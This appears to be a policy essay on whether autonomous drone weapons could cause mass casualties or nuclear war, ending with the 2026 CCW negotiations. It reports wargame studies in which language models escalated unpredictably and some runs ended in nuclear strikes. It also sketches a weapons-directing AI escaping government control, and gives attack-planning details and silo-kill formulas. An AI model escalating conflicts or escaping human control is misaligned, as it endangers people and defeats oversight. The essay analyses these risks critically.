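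Drones helped Hamas to break through the border, but people with guns did almost all the killing. The attack in Homs shows that a few drones can kill dozens if they carry explosives into a packed ceremony. That attack was not selective, and its victims included women and children.

The highest yearly toll comes from Sudan's civil war, where drones killed at least 2,670 combatants and civilians in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That total includes people killed by the Sudanese army's strikes. The army's opponent, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), holds territory and gets its drones from abroad, so it is closer to a state at war than to a terrorist cell.

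The Islamic State also behaved like a state when it built the most ambitious terrorist drone programme. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how the group put its drones under a central weapons committee, standardised its munitions and bought parts through legitimate businesses. Its control of parts of Syria and Iraq let it experiment with little interference. Terrorist drone methods changed little from 2018 to 2024, but the article predicts another burst of innovation as groups copy methods they see in Ukraine.

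A small group has more trouble finding pilots than drones. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek point out that anyone can order 50 drones online, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. They cite an estimate that a pilot's performance collapses when flying more than about four drones at once. A group could use software to coordinate the drones or train more pilots, though few groups can do the latter in secret. ORF's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024) also predicts that swarms will require more organisation and laboratory work than ordinary drones.

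*A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), a longer assessment by the same three researchers, lists mass casualties, precision, publicity and lower risk to the attackers as advantages of using many drones. It lists the skills required, a steep learning curve and the risk of failure as disadvantages. A group could develop the technology, get it from a friendly state, steal it or take it over through a cyberattack. The researchers thought jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants were the most likely users. Their assessment is largely theoretical, because no terrorist group had tried an attack on the scale they were considering.

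Terrorists also have simpler ways to kill. The Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people in 1995 with a bomb in a rented truck. At least one richer group tried a more complex weapon and killed fewer people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, trained chemists and its own chemical plant, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that year killed 13 people.

Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek coined the term "mass discriminatory terrorism" for an attack that kills many chosen people and few others. In one example they imagine, terrorists kill only their political opponents in a legislature. A group that depends on public sympathy might prefer such an attack to a truck bombing, which kills indiscriminately and could also kill its supporters.

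Criminal groups have less reason to want mass killing, because they mostly use violence to protect their income, intimidate officials and remove rivals. Selective weapons would suit those aims, but the groups would usually need only a few at a time.

### What Ukraine needed to attack in secret

Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Operation Spiderweb, is the best public evidence of what a covert launch requires. Only a few people knew the full plan, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, recruited a married couple living in Russia and vetted them with lie detectors. The couple set up front companies, rented warehouses, bought vehicles and assembled 150 drones. The lorry drivers did not know what they were carrying, and the SBU secretly checked them for links to Russian intelligence. The SBU's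 pilots trained for months and learned their target only at the last minute.

Even so, the plan nearly failed. One driver saw the drones after a roof shifted, but believed he was carrying them for watching wildlife. Another died when his cargo caught fire and exploded. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) says munitions exploded on the way to one of the five bases, so the strike on that base never took place. The Russian authorities failed to connect these events in time. But two serious problems in an operation with five launch sites suggest that one with 50 would be very hard to keep secret.

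The results were also smaller than Ukraine claimed. The SBU's anniversary account, *June 1, 2025*, says the drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes compared video with satellite images and confirmed 12 destroyed and two damaged, with possible damage to eight more. By that count, Ukraine used almost ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed, even though the aircraft were parked in the open.

According to the SBU, some of the drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Israel also attacked Iran with smuggled drones that June, so experienced state services carried out the two best-known operations of this kind. *Moving Targets*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, says a similar operation would be "highly ambitious" for extremist groups, though the parts are easy to buy and a smaller attack would take much less effort.

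A hundred thousand drones would be about 850 times the number Ukraine launched. An attacker might pack smaller drones more tightly, and would not need 850 times as many agents. But nobody has shown that a plot can grow that much and stay secret.

### Use that nobody intended

Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise and killed nine soldiers.

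*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that losing control of a physical weapon is usually a limited danger because the weapon soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. A single rogue machine therefore resembles an industrial accident more than a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar are more worried about software that can copy itself.

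Their argument implies a limit on how long an accident could last, but not on how many weapons could take part. A faulty command could launch an entire stockpile at once, and each drone might need only one flight to kill somebody. Alexey Turchin's scenario for human extinction starts with such a mistaken order. Owners could reduce the danger by storing drones without batteries or explosives. People would then have to prepare the drones before an attack, which would remove some of the advantage of a fleet that needs few people.

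An outsider might also take control of someone else's fleet. In 1997 Hezbollah reportedly intercepted unprotected video from Israeli drones and used it to plan an ambush that killed 12 commandos, according to *On the Horizon*. Hezbollah could watch the video but did not control the drones, and taking control would have been much harder. A drone that accepts no messages after launch is difficult to hijack, but its owner cannot call it back. Neither this design nor one that accepts messages protects against an insider with valid access.

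If governments lost control of an AI system that directs weapons, it could go on giving orders they did not want. If it controlled only the drones, they would still run down, as Dubber and Lazar expect. If it also ran the factories and supply lines, it could replace them. Aguirre adds that competition could make the software less predictable. An enemy who can predict what a weapon will do can exploit it, so armies have a reason to make their weapons improvise, even though they want to be able to predict them too. There is no good basis for estimating how likely such a loss of control is, but it would depend heavily on how much authority governments gave the system.

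### Does precision save civilians or encourage attacks?

Another comment below *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* makes the humanitarian case for drones. An operator can attack a fighter who is standing next to a civilian without hurting the civilian, and can take time to decide because he or she is in no danger. Soldiers could no longer blame fear or confusion for killing the wrong person. Aguirre accepts that precision can spare bystanders, but thinks fewer bystander deaths would make governments less reluctant to attack.

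American drone strikes offer some evidence for both views. In 2016 the US government said that 473 strikes outside its main war zones from 2009 to 2015, mostly by drones, had killed 64 to 116 civilians and about 2,500 fighters. If that is right, civilians made up less than 5 percent of the dead. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, estimated that such strikes killed 384 to 807 civilians during Barack Obama's presidency.

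The Bureau also counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. Civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 90 percent to keep total civilian deaths from rising. Precision may not have caused the increase in strikes, since Obama also had more drones and faced different threats. But drones let the United States keep attacking for years in countries where it was unwilling to send an army.

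Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied classified data on Afghanistan from 2010 and 2011, found that drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He partly blamed poor training. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul hit the car it was aimed at but killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because analysts had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist.

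Russian drone crews in Kherson, in southern Ukraine, have seen their victims clearly through their drones' cameras. A UN commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians there in under a year. It concluded that the crews had targeted civilians deliberately and that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The cameras made it harder for the crews to claim they had hit civilians by mistake, as the commenter expected, but the crews attacked anyway.

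Precision can save civilians when the attacker wants to spare them and knows who they are. Whether it saves lives overall depends on what the attacker would have done without it. A drone strike that replaces the bombing of a town probably saves lives, but many American strikes in Pakistan probably replaced no attack. For a government planning a massacre, precision removes one reason not to carry it out. None of this evidence comes from autonomous weapons, which could make attacks even easier to order and would take away the operator's chance to hold fire.

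### Tracing an attack

Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to reduce the fear of being caught. Operation Spiderweb shows how attackers could avoid capture, since the couple who assembled the drones left Russia four days before the attack. However, Ukraine announced its role almost immediately and published video of the attack, and terrorists often want credit too.

A state that wants to avoid blame may let someone else claim its attack. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and stopped more than half of the country's oil production. The Houthis of Yemen claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran, according to Kallenborn and colleagues. Iran denied it, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States openly attacked Iran in response. No one has claimed responsibility for the attack in Homs.

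Drone parts are poor evidence of who is responsible for an attack because so many are ordinary commercial products. Even a known supply route may not settle the question. For example, ACLED links the RSF's drones in Sudan to networks connected with the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

A very large attack would be easier to trace. If a tenth of 100,000 drones failed, investigators would have 10,000 to examine, and few countries could have made so many. Intelligence agencies would also have records of shipping, purchases and communications. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2013 that investigators had identified the group behind 97 percent of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. However, they were writing about nuclear terrorism, which has very few possible state sponsors, while drones could come from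 many more states.

Doubt about the attacker weakens deterrence. Suppose an attacker expects to gain B and to suffer retaliation that costs C, but only if the victim identifies it, which has a probability q. The threat deters the attacker if:

q × C > B

To deter an attacker who has a 97 percent chance of being identified, the harm from retaliation has to be only slightly greater than the gain the attacker hopes for. If the chance is 50 percent, the harm has to be twice as great as the gain. Delay has a similar effect, because public anger fades and allies lose interest.

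Better tracing would do little for people whose own government attacked them, since they would usually know who was responsible but be unable to punish it. Investigators might also prove which country owned a fleet but not whether its leaders had ordered the attack or it was an accident, and the victims might respond before they knew.

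## Could these weapons endanger the world by making nuclear war more likely?

Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms will soon kill a million people directly, but they see much more potential for a global catastrophe from the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. They also cite a forecast that 100 nuclear bombs on cities and industrial areas could ruin enough harvests to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists still dispute such models. Autonomous weapons that killed few people themselves could therefore still contribute to a global catastrophe by making nuclear war slightly more likely.

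Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI might make nuclear war more likely. Governments could let software take part in launch decisions, though few seem interested. AI could speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to think. It could fail in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as power grids. It could also spread false information during a crisis, help hackers attack nuclear command systems, or help one country find another's nuclear weapons.

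Most of these dangers would exist without any autonomous weapons, so evidence that AI makes nuclear war more likely does not show that autonomous weapons do. These weapons matter mainly in the loss of time and the hunt for nuclear forces, two of the six cases.

### How accuracy replaces explosive power

A counterforce attack aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Many of those weapons are missiles in silos, concrete shafts in the ground that can survive all but a very close explosion. An attacker can use a bigger bomb or aim better. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives a rough measure, K, of how well a warhead can destroy such a target:

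K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield, the energy of the explosion. CEP, or "circular error probable", is the radius around the target within which half the shots fall. Halving the CEP makes K four times as large. Getting the same increase from a bigger bomb would require eight times the yield, because K grows with Y^(2/3) and 8^(2/3) is 4. Leitenberg writes that halving the CEP raises K eightfold, but his formula gives a fourfold increase.

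The physicist David Hafemeister derives the same trade-off between accuracy and yield from blast pressure, which falls with the cube of the distance close to the explosion. According to his *Science and society test VIII* (1983), American missiles became about 20 times as accurate between 1954 and 1970. In theory, the United States could have cut warhead yields by a factor of 20³, or 8,000. It cut them by a factor of about 100 and used the rest of the gain to overcome stronger silos and improve the odds of success.

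Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys its target:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. Suppose it is 200 metres. If the CEP is also 200 metres, the chance of destroying the target is 1 − 0.5^1, or 50 percent. If the CEP falls to 100 metres, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent.

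An attacker with accurate enough missiles might be able to destroy nuclear missile silos without using nuclear weapons. Snyder calculates that American cruise missiles with conventional warheads, which land within about three metres of their aim point half the time, would usually have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying a Russian or Chinese silo. The calculation assumes that the missile reaches its target and uses simplified models of how the ground and the silo move, so Snyder calls for more detailed simulations to check it. A cruise missile takes nearly two hours to fly 1,600 kilometres, which gives the country under attack time to notice a large attack and launch its own missiles. Small attack drones are also slow, and their explosives are far too weak to threaten a silo.

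### Could a first strike destroy everything?

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is eroding the first two protections, while arms reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third. They summarised the argument in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief for the journal International Security.

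Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If accuracy alone explained that change, the median miss distance (CEP) would have shrunk about fivefold, which improves the odds of destroying a silo as much as a 120-fold increase in yield. In another article, Lieber and Press write that accurate nuclear strikes could produce almost no fallout and kill far fewer people. That might make leaders less reluctant to order them, much as Aguirre fears that precise drones would make governments less reluctant to attack.

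An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given silo may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose it sends two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead has a 94 percent chance of success. On average fewer than one silo would survive, but there would still be a 51 percent chance that at least one did, leaving a missile that could destroy a city.

That calculation also leaves out much that could go wrong. Missiles can fail, one explosion can wreck the next incoming warhead, and the victim may launch its own missiles before the warheads land. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates greatly exaggerated the losses from a Soviet attack on American silos because they ignored such problems.

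Mobile launchers are harder to hit because the attacker has to find them first. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile missiles without one confirmed kill, partly because Iraq used decoys. Lieber and Press answer that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved greatly since then. But decoys can improve too, and Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in a 2023 book that AI could help the side that hides, because fake launchers can also fool the software that looks for real ones.

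Submarines are the hardest to find. *New Era or New Error?* (Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, 2019) objects that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking America's missile submarines have become vulnerable. Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. That shows a fleet can be vulnerable even when its owner doesn't intend it to be, but many of those Soviet boats were noisy, and newer ones are much quieter.

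Strategists have also long disagreed about how safe an arsenal has to be. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, feared that if a Soviet strike destroyed most of America's land-based missiles, the president would not retaliate, because the Soviet Union would still have enough warheads to destroy American cities. According to Leitenberg, critics such as Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similar view today, that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent.

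The critics have the better argument about a calm leader deciding whether to start a war, but they say less about a frightened leader who thinks war has already begun. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the concern that smaller nuclear states might "go early and go massively" in a crisis to avoid losing their weapons. A country could make that mistake even if its opponent could not carry out a successful first strike.

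### What AI and drones add to the search

AI can shorten the time between a sighting and an attack. A mobile launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where a satellite detected it ten minutes ago, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If software cuts the delay to one minute, the area shrinks to about three square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow it further.

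Faster software cannot shorten the missile's flight time, though. During a 30-minute flight the launcher could move 30 kilometres, so the search area would grow to about 2,800 square kilometres unless the missile could change its aim on the way. A drone already circling overhead would not have this problem, but it would first have to reach the launchers, which Russia and China can keep deep inland behind air defences.

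Recognizing mobile launchers is a further obstacle. Maas and colleagues cite analysts who think machine learning will struggle to identify them because there are too few reliable pictures to train it on. General image recognition has improved greatly since they wrote in 2023, but pictures of secret launchers under camouflage are still scarce. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accepted in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI could help a country track launchers and submarines, but stressed that an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying them all.

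Submarines are hard to find at sea because the search area is so large. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of five million square kilometres and an underwater drone can detect it from five kilometres away. Each drone would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take about 64,000 drones. Waiting outside the submarine's port and following it out would take fewer, but the submarine's owner could look for the drones near the port and destroy them.

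Even drones that only watch could be dangerous. Maas and colleagues warn that a country might see drones loitering near its nuclear forces as scouts for a first strike.

Cheap armed drones are a more immediate threat to nuclear forces outside silos. Bombers, radars and submarines in port are "soft" targets, which can be damaged without a nuclear weapon or a very large bomb. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian radar at Armavir used to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Some of the bombers Ukraine attacked in June 2025 can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine was trying to limit Russia's conventional war, but an attacker preparing a nuclear strike might choose the same targets.

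Russia warned in its November 2024 doctrine that it may consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched and are crossing its border. Ukraine has since sent many large waves of drones across the border and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, which is some evidence that leaders tolerate more than their doctrines suggest. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the drones were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. It could have that fear if the same attack came from the United States.

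### Escalation at machine speed

Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a fight before anyone decided to. Suppose two countries keep armed drones near each other at sea, each set to return fire. If each exchange takes ten seconds and an officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, the drones will have had 30 exchanges by then.

Aguirre argues that competition would make such weapons faster and less predictable, and that pausing for a human decision would become a weakness. He thinks they would be unlikely to calm a fight down.

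Writers on the subject often compare this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. An exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important market for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. No outside body can pause a battle like this, although two governments could agree on limits beforehand.

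A fast clash between drones is several steps away from nuclear war. The fighting would have to spread beyond the machines, and leaders would have to fail to stop it over the following hours or days. It could become nuclear sooner if the drones hit equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because, as Maas and colleagues note, a country may mistake this for an attack on its nuclear command.

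In May 2025, India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed countries to use drones against each other on a large scale. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones. Missile strikes on air bases followed, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, after four days of fighting. The drones did not prevent the conflict from escalating, but they also did not cause leaders to lose control of it. People controlled most of the drones or programmed them for particular missions, so the conflict did not test how autonomous forces would react to one another.

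Wargames come closer to such a test. In one that RAND published in 2020, players represented countries in an East Asian crisis and chose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. Some players used that freedom to signal their resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game with imagined technology and rules its designers wrote, so it can show a possible path to war but not how likely it is.

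Other researchers have let AI models make the decisions. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models ran eight fictional countries. All five at times escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. He reported in February 2026 that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them.

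These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to go to war, but they are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. The models chose national policy from written descriptions, which is a different job from steering a drone towards a ship. They may also have treated the exercise as fiction, and no lives depended on their choices. Founders Pledge also warns about faster decisions and automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too readily. Automation bias could connect the risks from language models and autonomous weapons if leaders relied on AI advice to interpret a clash that machines had started.

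### Aguirre's expected-value argument

People who favour autonomous weapons often say they would save soldiers' lives. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre answers that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh that benefit. He assumes a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people, and cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 percent for the chance of such a war over the next few decades. He then supposes autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 5 percent to 5.5 percent. The expected number of additional deaths is between 500,000 and about 150 million.

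He makes the same comparison for a single war. Let S be the number of soldiers who would die in it, N the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and p the chance that the war turns nuclear. If people do the fighting, the expected number of deaths is:

S + pN

Suppose autonomous weapons replace all the soldiers but raise the chance of nuclear war by d. The expected number of deaths is then:

(p + d)N

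Autonomous weapons would, on average, cause more deaths than they prevent if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than the number of soldiers they save divided by the number of people a nuclear war would kill. If 50,000 soldiers would have died without the weapons and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the threshold is an increase of one in 20,000.

Aguirre assumed that S would be tens of thousands at most, but the war in Ukraine has killed several hundred thousand soldiers. If S were 500,000, the threshold would rise to one in 2,000, which is still very small. The threshold depends more on the size of the nuclear war. If the war stopped after a few explosions that killed a million people, saving 50,000 soldiers would justify an increase of up to five percentage points in the risk of such a war.

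The formula also overstates the benefit of autonomous weapons, because it assumes that they save every soldier. In Ukraine, drones protect many of their operators but cause most of the casualties on both sides. An army that replaces its infantry with machines may save its own soldiers but kill more of the enemy's.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that d is positive, meaning that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. If they lowered the chance by one in 20,000, the same reasoning would be a strong argument for building them. Nobody can measure such a small change. No two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, and the highest estimate Aguirre cites for the chance of one is 40 times the lowest. He therefore needs separate reasons to think the weapons would make nuclear war more likely, and his main ones are speed, unpredictability and cheaper attacks.

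### Could autonomous weapons steady deterrence?

The best evidence against Aguirre's premise comes from how people respond to losing a drone. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, ran wargames in which groups of security professionals responded to an enemy shooting down one of their aircraft. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less than groups that lost a crewed plane. This result fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In both the wargames and the 2019 incident, humans piloted the drones from the ground, and no machines fired back by themselves.

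Autonomous weapons might also prevent a war between nuclear powers. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he planned to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of unmanned systems if China invaded. If that threat made an invasion look hopeless, it would remove one of the most likely causes of a nuclear war. The threat would be a weaker deterrent if China thought it could destroy the drones in a surprise attack, because each side would then have a reason to attack first.

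Better surveillance can calm governments as well as threaten them. Hafemeister argued that spy satellites had probably made the arms race safer overall, because each side could count the other's missiles instead of assuming the worst. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that the space programme had been worth its cost because "I know how many missiles the enemy has." But following a submarine day and night is different from counting missiles in fixed silos, because it threatens the force its owner relies on to survive a first strike.

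Lieber and Press argue that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons can deter that enemy from starting a war, or from using nuclear weapons when it is losing one. They concede that this ability could also set off arms races and lead countries to deploy their weapons in more dangerous ways. The stronger country would get most of the benefit, and the danger would come from how the weaker one reacted.

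Automatic retaliation is a more extreme way to make deterrence more stable. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch its missiles, with a few people still involved, if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. A leader who trusts such a system has less need to fire at the first warning. But a warning may be false, and a fully automatic system might treat it as a real attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was an error.

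Aguirre's premise therefore seems more plausible for some uses than for others. Autonomous weapons could well make nuclear war more likely if they follow submarines, or if they face a nuclear rival's drones and have orders to return fire, but they might make it less likely if they defend a coastline.

Lin-Greenberg's players were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, which could lead to more incidents. If drones halved the chance that each incident led to war but tripled the number of incidents, the overall danger would rise by about half.

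## Can international law keep such weapons from emerging?

A government that sent drones to kill every member of an ethnic group would break existing international law. The Genocide Convention of 1948 forbids such killing in war and in peace, whatever the weapon. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs armed conflict, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It also requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, and forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

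Even the governments most opposed to a new treaty accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are legal. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and the United States and Türkiye never joined the protocol.

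None of these rules limits how many people a weapon may kill. Soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets in any number. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, German machine guns and artillery killed more than 19,000 British soldiers, and today's law would not have forbidden those killings. A fleet of autonomous weapons that killed 100,000 enemy soldiers in a day could also be lawful if it spared civilians, the wounded and anyone who tried to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by signalling to the pilot through the camera, but an autonomous weapon would have to recognise the signal without a pilot.

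IHL sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths either. Suppose 100,000 drones each attack one soldier, and one attack in ten also kills a civilian. Ten thousand civilians would die, yet a commander could argue that the harm in each attack was proportionate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break IHL, but it could not decide whether that held when a state's survival was at stake. If the general rules do not clearly forbid even nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to forbid drones just for being used in large numbers.

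Existing law restrains a crude mass weapon much more than a precise one, as long as the victims are soldiers. Bombing a whole city district to kill the soldiers in it is illegal, but attacking each soldier separately may not be.

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies only in armed conflict. A ruler who used drones to kill protesters would break human rights law, but governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which does not cover riots and other internal disturbances. A new CCW protocol would not cover them either unless its members broadened its scope.

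### What governments agreed in September 2026

The CCW has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. In 2023 fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol on autonomous weapons (in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The members instead told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" and did not decide what kind of instrument it would be.

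The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' unofficial transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that IHL applies to it and require human judgement and control. They also include measures to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

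A draft dated December 2025, which the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems discussed in March 2026, was stronger in some ways. It included a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. Most of the draft's other prohibitions concerned use, so this paragraph was the main one that could have stopped a government from building and storing such weapons.

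In den Bosch removed the paragraph a day before the end. He explained in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

The United States and Russia then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post report. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that states consider ethics, and that a person review military targets AI had identified. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and documents it had seen. Austria's public complaint about last-minute changes from "a few delegations" supports the general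 account.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, told reporters that the final report also dropped references to design and development and narrowed the legal framework from international law to international humanitarian law. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader than that. Either way, the text does little to address killing in peacetime.

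The definition could also complicate rules on selective weapons. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained hours before the adoption that the definition covers a system that chooses for itself among a category of targets. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular military formation. His explanation implies that a weapon sent against such a group may fall outside the definition.

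An attacker who loaded photographs of 1,000 named people into a fleet of drones could claim to have chosen a specific group too. The claim would be weak, because the drones would still have to identify which faces matched the photographs. But it would become easier to make as the weapons became more selective.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to Anews, the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, and "an instrument" need not mean a treaty, which may be why so many states supported it. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a similar resolution in the General Assembly in December 2024, according to Fakti.bg.

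The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for the Review Conference they hold every five years. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the members agreed that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

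This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. But the group still works by consensus, so the governments that blocked treaty negotiations in November can block them again in 2028.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a much faster process, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. According to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can agree on treaties in 15 months and dismissed an American suggestion to spend five years on the mandate alone.

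### Who wants a treaty

Russia is the most open opponent of new prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for them, that autonomous weapons could make international humanitarian law easier to respect, and that each state should decide how people control its own weapons. The Insider reports that in November Russia demanded limits on participation by EU representatives and nongovernmental organisations. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately while the American delegation looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*.

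The United States also opposes binding rules, but on more specific grounds. In 2025 it argued that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It said that states understood such phrases differently and that combining them left more room for disagreement. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires. The objection has some merit, since Türkiye accepted the September text only on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct.

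China's position commits it to little. In September it asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and The Guardian later counted it among the states that supported a protocol or were ready to accept one. In a 2022 working paper, however, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that combine several features, including full autonomy, indiscriminate killing and no means of stopping them once they start. A fleet that killed selectively and could be switched off would be acceptable under that description.

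LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. This is surprising for a country testing such weapons in a war, though being open to a protocol does not commit Ukraine to any particular rule. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye wanted a non-binding document, and Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding commitments.

Support for a treaty grew during the year. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March. By November, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and The Guardian counted more than 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Few of the largest makers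 of armed drones are among these states.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It said the conference had missed an opportunity.

### What each rule would do to a mass weapon

Most proposed rules address other problems, such as accountability for mistakes, and would affect a mass weapon only indirectly.

| Rule | Effect on a weapon that kills many chosen people | Large fleets against vehicles |
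|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Forbids it, however accurate it is | Legal |
| Ban on unpredictable systems | Forbids it until its makers can show that it is reliable | Legal once reliable |
| A person approves every target | Makes a large attack need many reviewers | Legal with enough reviewers |
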